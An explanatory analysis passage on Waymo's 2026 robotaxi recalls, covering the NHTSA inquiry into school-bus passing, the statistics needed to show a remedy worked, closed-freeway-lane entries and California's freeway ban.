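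In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether Waymo's remedy had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The update may still have helped. If the fleet met five times as many stopped buses afterwards, the number of violations could rise while the rate per bus fell. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

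Suppose the cars illegally passed one in 200 stopped buses before a repair, and Waymo wants to show that the rate is now below one in 2,000. To be 95 per cent confident, it needs about 6,000 encounters without a violation. If the fleet meets 100 stopped buses each school day, that takes 12 weeks of term. With one violation, it needs about 9,500 encounters. Simulation and staged tests with real buses are faster, and would let Waymo find a failed repair before it endangered children on the road.

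The freeway figures have the same gap, because the reports do not give the number of closures the cars passed correctly. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eight in the 37 days to 6 November, but the fleet also changed in size. Clustering weakens the comparison further, because a single badly marked closure can account for several entries.

### Waymo's safety record and California's ban

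Waymo replies to such criticism that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the evidence for this on city streets is strong. It also reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed freeway lanes. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 gives an idea of what its software can do. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and by Waymo's account the car slowed from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, losing almost nine-tenths of its kinetic energy. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. An open question is whether 17 miles an hour was already too fast beside parked cars near a school.

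California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". AutoSpies reports that the events behind the ban included incidents in construction zones and one in which a car briefly used the shoulder to get around a line of police vehicles holding back traffic.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot show that the cars are safe there. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. After 11 entries without a collision, the chance of a collision at each entry could still be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a crash at freeway speed among road workers could easily kill several people. The regulator stopped one kind of driving that had gone wrong again after a recall and left the city service running, so it did not need to show that Waymo's cars are worse than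 human drivers overall.

The ban also took effect before Waymo filed the federal recall for closed lanes. California could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate, whereas NHTSA normally has to gather evidence that a defect exists. A permit also lets the state decide what evidence to require before the cars return.

On 20 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The two recalls it had just filed appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Before lifting the ban, the DMV could ask for simulated runs through lane closures from several states, track tests with cones missing or knocked over, and a period of freeway driving with a trained person at the wheel. It could then let a few cars back at a time and stop them all the first time one wrongly entered a closed lane.
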